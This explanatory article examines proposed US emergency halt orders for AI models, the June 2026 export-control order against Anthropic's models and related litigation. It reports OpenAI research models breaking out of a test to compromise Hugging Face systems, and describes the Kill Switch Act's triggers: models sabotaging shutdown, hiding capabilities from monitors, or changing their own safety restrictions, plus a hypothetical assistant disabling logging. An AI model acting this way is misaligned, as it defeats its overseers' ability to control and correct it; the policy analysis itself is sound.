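# Emergency halt orders for AI training and deployment without a prior hearing

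## What is an emergency halt order?

An emergency halt order is a binding government order that stops or restricts an AI model's training, deployment or internal use and takes effect before the developer has had a hearing. Lawyers call the wider practice summary action, in which officials act first and a hearing officer or court reviews the decision afterwards. For example, a health inspector may seize spoiled meat before its owner has had a hearing.

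Emergency halt orders for AI exist mostly as proposals. Two bills in the U.S. House of Representatives would create them. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have the Secretary of Commerce issue the orders, while the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give that power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Neither had become law by late November 2026, when Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the Kill Switch Act was still in committee.

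Both bills target the largest systems. The FRONTIER Act covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later rounds of training. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each continuously performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take about twelve days to reach that total, and real training runs last weeks or months. A training run produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

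### The ordinary sequence and the emergency one

American agencies normally give a company notice and a hearing before they decide whether to act against it, and the company can appeal after the decision takes effect. In an emergency, the agency makes its decision and puts it into effect before the hearing, and the appeal follows the hearing.

Marlow Systems, an invented developer, sells access to an invented model, Marlow 3. On day 0, a customer gives a federal agency conversation logs in which the model appears to help a stranger plan an attack on the software that runs a regional power grid. The ordinary dates in the table are also invented, and are probably fast for a federal agency. The emergency dates follow the time limits in the FRONTIER Act and assume that Marlow asks for a hearing three days after the order arrives. The bill calls the short first order a "provisional order", which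 a longer "final order" may replace.

| Event | Ordinary sequence | Emergency sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Agency receives the logs | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Marlow learns of the allegation | Day 14, by written notice | Day 1, from the order itself |
| Marlow gets a hearing | Day 60 | Day 34 at the latest |
| Officials decide to halt the model | Day 90 | Day 1 |
| Customers lose access to Marlow 3 | Day 100 | Day 1 |
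| Marlow can ask a court to review the order | After day 90 | Once a final order replaces the provisional one |

If the logs are genuine, the ordinary sequence leaves a dangerous model on sale for a hundred days. If somebody uses it to attack the grid on day 50, the order comes after the harm and is a late halt. If a competitor forged the logs, the emergency sequence produces a mistaken halt, and Marlow may lose about five weeks of sales before its hearing.

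Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard, even before a provisional order. To issue an emergency order without those steps, the Secretary would have to determine in writing that the danger was too imminent to allow time for them.

### What an order can stop

An order can be partial. The FRONTIER Act would allow an order that covers only one group of users, one purpose or one channel of access, or that applies only while certain safeguards are missing. How much an order achieves and how hard it is to undo depend on which activity it covers.

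Staff can stop a training run simply by ending the jobs that occupy the chips. Hardware in a large cluster fails often, so developers already save checkpoints, which are copies of the half-trained weights and whatever else the software needs to resume. A run that restarts from a checkpoint loses only the work since the last save. Lost time is harder to recover, because the developer pays full price for idle rented chips while rivals keep training. A provisional order could last 45 days, the longest the bill allows, while the run estimated above takes twelve. The checkpoint also remains on the developer's disks, and staff can run the half-trained model from it unless the order covers internal use.

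Deployment means making a model available to people outside the developer. Most commercial models run on servers that the developer owns or rents, and customers reach them through an app or a programming interface (API), so the developer can switch the service off centrally. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop inference (the computation that turns a user's request into an answer), cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down. The bill also lists milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability, or moving customers' operations to an earlier version. A company under an order would have to preserve the model's weights and its operating records, so it could restore the service quickly if the order ended. Its customers may be worse placed, because they had no part in the case and some will have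 built daily operations on the model. This is presumably why the bill tells the Secretary to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

Switching off a model does not undo the actions it has already started. *AI's kill switch*, an October 2026 opinion article in Gulf News, gives the example of an AI agent (a model that acts through other software) that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment. The article also cites August 2026 guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises that emergency controls may have to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure running their models.

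In practice, a halt order works mainly because the developer obeys it. If the developer refuses, cutting the electricity is a poor alternative. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut an AI system's power fast enough. Officials might not know which building the system was running in, and in two recent events on-site backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection.

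Compliance with a halt order is hardest to check for internal use, meaning the developer's own use of a model, whether or not outsiders can reach it. Employees and automated agents may use the model to write code or run experiments, and stopping them means revoking credentials and ending processes inside a private network. Customers would not notice if the work continued. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials would verify compliance through audits, on-site inspections or the system's operating data. Internal use matters because a model can do harm before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's research models broke out of a cybersecurity test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

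Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and a halt order is much more effective before publication than after. Until then, the developer can easily comply by not uploading the file, and can upload it later if the order is lifted. Once the weights are public, strangers hold copies on their own machines. An order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them, but it probably would not cover an unconnected person running a downloaded copy. A California state report on AI safety acknowledges that it is hard to disable models already on independent outside servers, according to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan. The same problem arises when weights are stolen.

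### Due process, licences and section 558(c)

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the federal government to take away a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fourteenth Amendment puts the same limit on the states. Companies count as persons under both. Due process requires a fair procedure, in which the company learns what the government alleges and gets to answer before somebody impartial. A court first asks whether the company held anything the Constitution protects, such as ownership of a model or a permission it may keep unless it breaks a rule (an "entitlement"). If it did, the court asks how much procedure the government owed and whether that had to come before the loss. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, judged the due process risk negligible for a scheme in which developers need government approval before release, though they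 urged regulators to define what entitlement a developer has and when it begins. Their conclusion does not extend to emergency orders, because a developer whose model already serves paying customers has much more to lose than one still waiting for approval.

Suspending a licence is the established measure closest to an emergency halt order. A licence is a permission that the law requires for a particular activity, such as operating a nuclear reactor, and suspending it makes the activity unlawful until the permission is restored. American AI developers hold no such licence. *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), by the law firms Slaughter and May and Cravath, notes that no single comprehensive federal law governs the development or deployment of AI. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 ruled out mandatory licensing before new models are released, according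 to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. An emergency halt order would therefore forbid something the developer had until then been free to do.

The Administrative Procedure Act, which sets the basic procedure for US federal agencies, contains the general rule for suspending licences. Section 558(c) of title 5 of the US Code, as reproduced in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, requires an agency, before suspending, withdrawing or revoking a licence, to give the holder written notice of the facts behind the action and a chance to show or achieve compliance. The agency need not do so if the holder acted wilfully, or if public health, interest or safety "requires otherwise". It can therefore suspend a dangerous reactor's licence first and hear the holder's objections afterwards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar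 clause in its rule *Revocation, suspension, and modification*, with an exception for the common defense and security as well as for public health and safety.

The exception in section 558(c) removes only the early warning. The licensee keeps its other rights, including any constitutional right to a hearing afterwards. The exception also gives an agency no new power, because section 558(b) allows an agency to impose a sanction only within the jurisdiction Congress has delegated to it. Without a licence to suspend, section 558(c) serves more as a precedent for AI halt orders than as a means of issuing them.

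### Pauses, fines, revocations and moratoria

A developer that pauses work voluntarily can resume whenever it likes. Official pressure can make a voluntary pause hard to distinguish from an ordered one. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers after a government request, according to *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, a note by the law firm Spencer Fane. Such a request may work much like an order, but it gives the developer no formal decision to contest.

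A fine punishes a violation but doesn't stop the model from running. The government can collect the money as easily next year as today, so it has little reason to skip the hearing. Under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown immediately, and the company's petition for reconsideration would not suspend the order. But the Secretary would have to give the company reasonable notice and an opportunity for a hearing before fining it for disobeying.

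An emergency halt order is meant to be temporary, and officials must keep justifying it, whereas revocation ends a permission permanently. Under the FRONTIER Act, even a final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding based on current facts. An order that officials renewed repeatedly would have nearly the same effect as revocation.

A moratorium is a general ban that a legislature imposes on a whole class of activity, without evidence against any one company and so without individual hearings. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, according to Converge Digest. The bill would stop all building and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation that expressly ends the ban, according to its summary, *Section by Section*.

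### Speed against error

Supporters of emergency orders argue mainly that waiting for a hearing could take too long. Mark and Scher point out that American regulation has tended to follow disaster: the Federal Aviation Administration was created after a midair collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and the Dodd-Frank banking law passed after unemployment had peaked in the Great Recession. They doubt that this pattern is safe with AI systems that might escape human control, and they worry that ordinary administrative procedure is too slow for the pace of the technology. They prefer requiring approval before release, which would prevent the emergency. But approval schemes miss some dangers, and a hearing that ends after the weights are public or an attack has begun is too late to prevent either. Representative Nathaniel Moran, who introduced the Kill Switch Act with Ted Lieu, argues in *Lawmakers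 push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* that AI should keep advancing while people retain the ability to control it.

Opponents argue that in the first hours, before anyone has tested the evidence, officials know so little that they could shut down a harmless product on which thousands of businesses rely. Frazier's *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), published on the legal site Lawfare, objects that lawmakers have defined the power too loosely, leaving it dangerously unclear who would decide, what would be shut off and what would justify doing so. Others fear abuse. The James Madison Institute, writing about White House vetting of models before release, warns that an administration standing between a developer and its revenue can extract concessions. An emergency order would put officials in the same position, with less time for anyone to object. A recent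 example is from June 2026, when the Trump administration used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models out of public access, without explicit authority from Congress and in near-total secrecy, according to the Center for American Progress.

An emergency halt order is useful against a danger that develops over days or weeks, from a model whose location and operator officials know. An ordinary hearing is quick enough for a danger that builds over months, and no order will arrive in time for one that unfolds in minutes. Colgan and colleagues similarly find the case for a power shutdown strongest when a moderately dangerous system runs on identifiable hardware. Much of the disagreement over emergency orders is about how common such cases will be. People who think they will be common can accept a fair number of mistaken halts, while those who think they will be rare expect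 officials to mostly halt the wrong models.

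## Can the US government already stop an AI model without a hearing?

No US statute gives officials a general power to halt an AI model. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on which goods and technology may go abroad, to force Anthropic to take two of its models offline worldwide within hours, without a hearing. The department's legal authority to do this was doubtful, and export controls would do much less against a training run inside the United States.

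### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release beforehand, according to a person close to the company cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

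Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12. The letter, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic "until further notice" to apply for a licence before exporting either model to any destination or transferring it to any foreign person, wherever located, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobedience. Americans could still lawfully use the models, but Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The shutdown seems to have taken longer, because Willison (2026), a programmer who ran a script to check, did not lose access to Fable 5 until 9:59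 p.m.

Lutnick's letter gave a legal reason but few facts. He wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, but did not explain how the models would help them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

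The administration and Anthropic disagree about whether the company had a chance to fix the problem first. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to repair the safeguard or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both his account and the company's. According to Reuters' source, the administration first made contact on the same Friday as the letter, so any warning may have lasted only hours. On June 18, four members of Congress asked Lutnick when his department had first raised its concerns and whether it had shown the developer the facts behind them (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked what evidence the department had required and what would persuade it to lift the order. One of the four, Ted Lieu, introduced the AI Kill Switch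 Act.

The order ended through negotiation. Anthropic's staff met officials almost daily, and on June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which the company says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised to work with the government on security protocols for these models and future ones. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*.

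Anthropic's tests suggest that the halt was a mistake. Every model the company tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. If so, the order denied attackers almost nothing they couldn't get from other products. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, although more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Sacks, however, described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable. A hearing officer could have checked both accounts against the Amazon report, but there was none.

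### How an export control reaches a model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before certain goods or technology leave the country. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system under the Export Administration Regulations. Officials can put an item on a public control list, usually after asking for comments. They can also notify a single company, in a confidential "is informed" letter, that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. The company must stop those transactions at once and apply for a licence before it can resume them. According to Just Security, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China.

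Commerce needed to treat access to the model as an export, because Anthropic did not ship the model anywhere. When a customer abroad types a prompt, Anthropic's servers run the model and send back only the answer. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a prompt releases the technology, since the user never sees the weights or source code. The bureau has classified cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, and it wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not by itself a release.

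Commerce could plausibly reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of using this process, called distillation. But according to the Harvard essay, the regulations don't treat releasing finished software as releasing its source code, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the code from the software. Rozenshtein suggests that Commerce might also treat particular answers as controlled technology, for example if they contained information necessary to build tools for a cyberattack. That would support blocking dangerous answers, but to justify banning all foreign use, Commerce would have to prove that Anthropic's filters could not separate them from the rest. He also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls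 to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered it.

The order's scope was another weakness. Lutnick relied on a regulation about military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, yet he restricted foreign nationals everywhere. He also relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies. The four members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process the statute requires for such controls.

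Even if Commerce was right about the law, export control is a poor substitute for an emergency halt statute. Congress designed it for decisions about what may leave the country, where delay usually means a late shipment. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including section 558(c) and the ordinary provisions for judicial review. A company can still sue on the ground that officials exceeded their authority under the statute or violated the Constitution, but the government does not have to schedule a hearing. Commerce can issue temporary denial orders, which suspend a company's export privileges for a fixed period, but for the June order Lutnick chose a licence requirement with no end date.

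Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built on Anthropic's models, sued on June 23 and asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order. The controls ended a week later. A similar order could easily do most of its damage before a judge ruled on the merits.

### Stopping a training run inside the United States

An export order cannot directly forbid an American company from training a model in the United States. It could bar foreign employees from handling the weights, which would slow a laboratory that depends on those employees, but citizens and permanent residents could keep working. Rozenshtein warns that such an order might also exclude researchers the company needs to fix the danger.

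The International Emergency Economic Powers Act has a similar gap. After declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat, the president can use it to block financial transactions and dealings in property in which a foreign national has an interest. The Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. The power would be hard to apply to a domestic company training a model on its own chips, although a foreign investor or a foreign-owned data center might supply the necessary interest. The act also forbids controls on "informational materials", and Legion argues in its suit that this protects a deployed model and its answers.

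The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, is designed to compel production rather than stop it. It lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other business and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply its models without restrictions. Officials could perhaps stop a training run indirectly by claiming its chips for defense work, but they would have to show that the military needed the chips, even though their real concern was the model.

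### The supply-chain designation

Hegseth's threat came out of a contract dispute. His department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24 he gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The administration also banned defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business, and designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds.

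Anthropic could keep training its models and selling them to everybody else, so none of this was an emergency halt order. But officials acted before hearing the company's side. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after taking two of the three actions Anthropic challenged, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

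Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two statutes. CGTN (2026) reported that a judge in California provisionally blocked one designation on March 26, about a month after the first announcement. On August 27 the court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech, and the Fifth Amendment by denying it the process required beforehand. Officials had shown no urgency that could justify skipping that process. The judge pointed out that the department had kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic immediately after calling it a security threat, and had told the company "we are very close here".

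The second case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which refused in April to suspend the other designation. The court compared "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with interference in military procurement during a war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The statute in this case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product, while the statute in the California case requires a risk of sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's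 motive. The court also rejected Anthropic's free-speech and due process claims and its objection that the department had less drastic options.

Anthropic has challenged the September ruling. On November 13, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) described the designation as still a risk for contractors. The California injunction also remains in effect, but it doesn't cover the second statute, so the government can keep excluding Claude from defense work. After the two rulings, developers can't predict how much a court will defer to an official's claim of urgency. The rulings came about six and seven months after the government acted, much longer than the eighteen days the export order lasted.

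### Voluntary review and the argument over licensing

On June 2, ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed the executive order that ruled out mandatory licensing. It created a framework, voluntary on paper, in which developers of advanced models give the government access before wider release. Agencies can then test a model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards while the developer can still change them.

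Critics argue that such a system can become licensing without a statute. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the White House's request, but objected that this should not become "the long-term default" (Gold 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). The limited release began on June 26, the day Lutnick partly lifted the controls on Anthropic, and OpenAI's executives almost certainly knew what had happened to their rival. The James Madison Institute's warning about officials extracting concessions also fits the terms on which Anthropic got its models back, which covered future releases as well as the two models in dispute.

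If anything, the informal system protects companies less than licensing does, because a company with an ordinary federal licence can at least invoke section 558(c). Reuters' source said the government had approved Fable 5, but Anthropic still lost the model three days after its release. The strongest counterevidence is that the White House did not ban GPT-5.6, and an early request to limit a release is much less disruptive than a recall.

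The case for using export controls in June rests on the need for speed. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* argues that if officials believed a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical merits later. Summary action is ordinarily justified this way, and the argument is a fair defense of the first few days. It is less persuasive for the second week, when officials had access to the report, the model and Anthropic's engineers.

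Rozenshtein mainly criticizes the letter for containing no standard by which anyone could judge it. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the order against a company he had already tried to blacklist. Because the government published no findings, outsiders could not tell whether the order was a security measure or a continuation of that quarrel. Anthropic said in its June 12 statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts, and Rozenshtein likewise wants Congress to write the standards and the procedure. A new statute would not automatically stop the government from using the export route, which is presumably why the FRONTIER Act has a clause making its own procedure the only one allowed.

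## What would the two emergency-order bills in Congress do?

Members of the House introduced both bills on July 23, 2026, about three weeks after Commerce lifted its last controls on Anthropic's models. Each bill would give officials express power to halt an AI model. In June, they had to stretch export law to do so. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would let the Secretary of Commerce act before any harm occurred, but an order would end on a fixed date unless the Secretary justified it again. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security act only after an incident, but the incident could be much smaller than the harm the FRONTIER Act covers, and the order would have no end date.

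### What Commerce would have to find

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's work on a frontier model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

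The incident must also be of a listed kind. One kind is a model giving someone help, not publicly available, in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. The others are a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, and evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes the federal government's own lawful activity and information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

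In the Marlow example, Commerce would have to conclude that the model's advice on attacking power-grid software counted as help with a cyber weapon, that the stranger could not have found it elsewhere, and that the attack could foreseeably cause harm on the required scale. Much of the cost of a blackout is lost business, which may not count as damage to property, so Commerce would probably have a stronger case if it relied on deaths and injuries.

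The word "imminent" limits the bill less than it seems to. Under the bill, an imminent catastrophic risk is a "present or impending" one, but the disaster itself can be further off. Read literally, this covers a model that creates a material chance today of a catastrophe several years away. A court would probably read the phrase more narrowly, but Commerce could rely on the broad reading for weeks before a court could rule.

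The emergency power would also reach more companies than some of its supporters suggest, because any entity that has trained a frontier model, or started to train one, could receive an order, even if it had no revenue. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, praised the bill for focusing on a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That is true of the audit duties, which depend on a developer's revenue and spending, but not of the emergency power.

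The text is less clear about a training run in progress. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer could argue that a run that has used half that many doesn't yet involve a frontier model. Commerce could reply that the bill expressly covers developers who have only begun training. That seems the better reading, since the power to suspend "development" would otherwise start only when most of the computation was over.

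### How an order would start

Commerce might learn of a danger from the developer, which would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a private auditor with a federal licence. If the auditor determined that poor safeguards had created an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours for a possible emergency order.

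The Secretary could ignore a referral. Referrals would also start late, because Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year to hire an auditor after the first suitable one got its licence. The emergency power has no such delay, so the Secretary might issue the first orders without any auditor's advice. The Secretary would still have to consult the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but could overrule that official.

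A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination, and the Secretary could issue one before anyone had prepared a technical assessment. If the Secretary gave no advance notice, the Secretary would have to give the developer a prompt chance to fix the problem afterwards. The order would have to identify the model and the activity that creates the risk, give a preliminary basis, and say what Commerce is restricting and when the developer must comply. It would also have to state the criteria for lifting the restrictions and describe any fix that would remove the danger. Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic contained no criteria for lifting restrictions.

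Unless the Secretary chose otherwise, the order would cover modified versions of the model, including fine-tuned and compressed copies. It would also cover any later model trained in substantial part on the halted model's answers, weights or internal representations. Marlow could not avoid an order against Marlow 3 by training a replacement, Marlow 4, on its answers. A sister model that Marlow had already finished would stay on sale unless the Secretary named it in the order or added it later.

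### The timetable of a Commerce order

The FRONTIER Act gives a developer ten days after receiving a provisional order to ask for an expedited hearing. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that is earlier. A final order replaces it only if the Secretary issues one while the provisional order is still in effect. The table shows the dates for Marlow, counting from the day the order arrives.

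| Step | Marlow asks on day 3 | Marlow asks on day 10 | Marlow never asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the hearing decision | Day 33 | Day 40 | None |
| Earliest final order | After the decision | After the decision | Day 11 |
| Latest end of the provisional order | Day 40 | Day 45 | Day 45 |
| Latest end of a first final order | Day 130 | Day 135 | Day 135 |

Asking on day 3 instead of day 10 makes the latest possible end of the provisional order only five days earlier. Commerce has a strong reason to meet its deadline for a decision. If the Secretary missed it, Marlow would not win automatically, but Commerce could not issue a final order until it had decided, and the provisional order would still lapse on day 45. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order unless the facts were materially different.

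At the hearing, the Secretary would have to give Marlow all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill does not define that term. The Secretary could choose the hearing officer, who might be a department employee.

A final order requires a written finding that gives its factual basis and the principal reasons. If Commerce has published relevant testing methods, it must apply them and attach the results. The Secretary may renew the order for up to 90 days at a time, with no limit on the number of renewals. Three renewals could keep it in force until day 405.

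Marlow would not get another hearing at each renewal. It could apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer. The Secretary would have to lift all or part of the order once Marlow met the stated criteria or the danger had passed. After a refusal, the Secretary could summarily reject any later application that offered no new facts.

Commerce would have to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with redactions for security and trade secrets. It would not have to publish provisional orders, so Marlow's customers might not learn that the government had caused an outage unless Marlow or Commerce chose to tell them. Congressional committees would receive a copy of every order within three days.

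### Courts, penalties and rival powers

No court could review a provisional order until Commerce had issued a final one. If Commerce let the provisional order lapse, no judge would ordinarily rule on whether it had been lawful. A mistaken halt could last 45 days without any court examining the evidence.

The bill has an exception for claims that section 8, or the structure or authority of the Secretary under the act, violates the Constitution. Marlow could argue on the first day that Congress may not authorize halts without a prior hearing. It is less clear that Marlow could argue then that Commerce was using this order to punish its speech, as Anthropic argued successfully in California against the supply-chain designation, because the exception seems to cover only complaints about the statute. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* is a poor guide here because it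 mentions that the federal district court in Washington has exclusive jurisdiction but not that the court must wait for a final order.

After a final order, Marlow could sue in that court, which would have to set a schedule within ten days. The bill sets no deadline for the ruling, and the order would stay in force unless the judge suspended it. The judge could set it aside only if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under this standard, courts check an agency's reasoning without substituting their own judgment. Marlow could then appeal to the D.C. Circuit within 30 days.

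A developer that violated an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day for each violation. Anyone who wilfully broke an order, or directed others to break it, could face a fine of up to $1 million and ten years in prison. The Attorney General could also get an injunction without the usual proof of irreparable harm. In such a case the developer could not argue that the final order was invalid. To do that, it would have to bring its own lawsuit and comply with the order in the meantime.

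Under the exclusivity clause, federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through section 8. A developer could sue to block any other action taken wholly or substantially on that ground. But the clause applies only if catastrophic risk is the government's reason for acting, and Lutnick's stated reason in June was possible use by foreign military intelligence. If a future secretary gave the same reason, the developer would first have to prove that the real concern was catastrophe. The clause also binds only the federal government, so a state could arguably create its own halt power.

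### The Homeland Security order

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue emergency orders through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Before issuing one, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" had already occurred outside structured testing.

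An incident qualifies if a model sabotages a lawful instruction to shut down, or hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. It also qualifies if the model does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The last category is loss of control, in which a model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions and gaining unauthorized access to its weights.

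Most of these incidents would count even if they hurt nobody. A coding assistant that disabled a logging program to finish a customer's task would arguably trigger the power. But officials could not act on a foreseen danger before an incident occurred. Marlow 3 did what the stranger asked and hid nothing, so Homeland Security probably could not halt it until the attack on the grid had happened. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce might be able to act earlier, based on the logs.

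The exclusion for testing has received attention because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. The drafters almost certainly did not have that breach in mind, because the copy of the bill on Lieu's website has a drafting date of July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) nonetheless presents the breach as the event behind the bill.

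The bill seems to cover an unreleased model if it belongs to a covered company, although the drafting leaves room for argument. A covered company must sell access to a large AI system and earn at least $500 million a year from it, but the definition of a covered system depends only on what its computing would cost. The same article describes covered systems as those that companies offer to third parties, which would exclude the unreleased model OpenAI was testing, but the bill applies that condition to the company. A laboratory that sold nothing would not be covered, however dangerous its models.

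The cost threshold is $100 million at current cloud prices. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, the twelve-day run on 100,000 chips that reaches the FRONTIER Act's threshold would cost about $86 million. Real runs use chips less efficiently and cost more, so the two thresholds are fairly close today. As computing gets cheaper, a model will need more of it to reach $100 million, unless Homeland Security changes the definition in its annual update.

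The Secretary could order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, from suspending certain accounts to a full shutdown. The listed measures concern running a model and giving people access to it, not training it. The list is not exhaustive, but a developer would have a good argument that the bill does not cover training runs.

The company could petition the Secretary for reconsideration within 48 hours. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order, and the bill does not require it to wait for the Secretary's answer, so judges could see the case weeks earlier than under the FRONTIER Act. They might have little to examine, because Homeland Security would not have to give the company its evidence or hold a hearing on the order. The bill also does not set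 an expiry date for the order or require the Secretary to lift it after the company fixes the fault. The company would have to persuade the Secretary or a court to lift it, and could argue that it was no longer proportionate.

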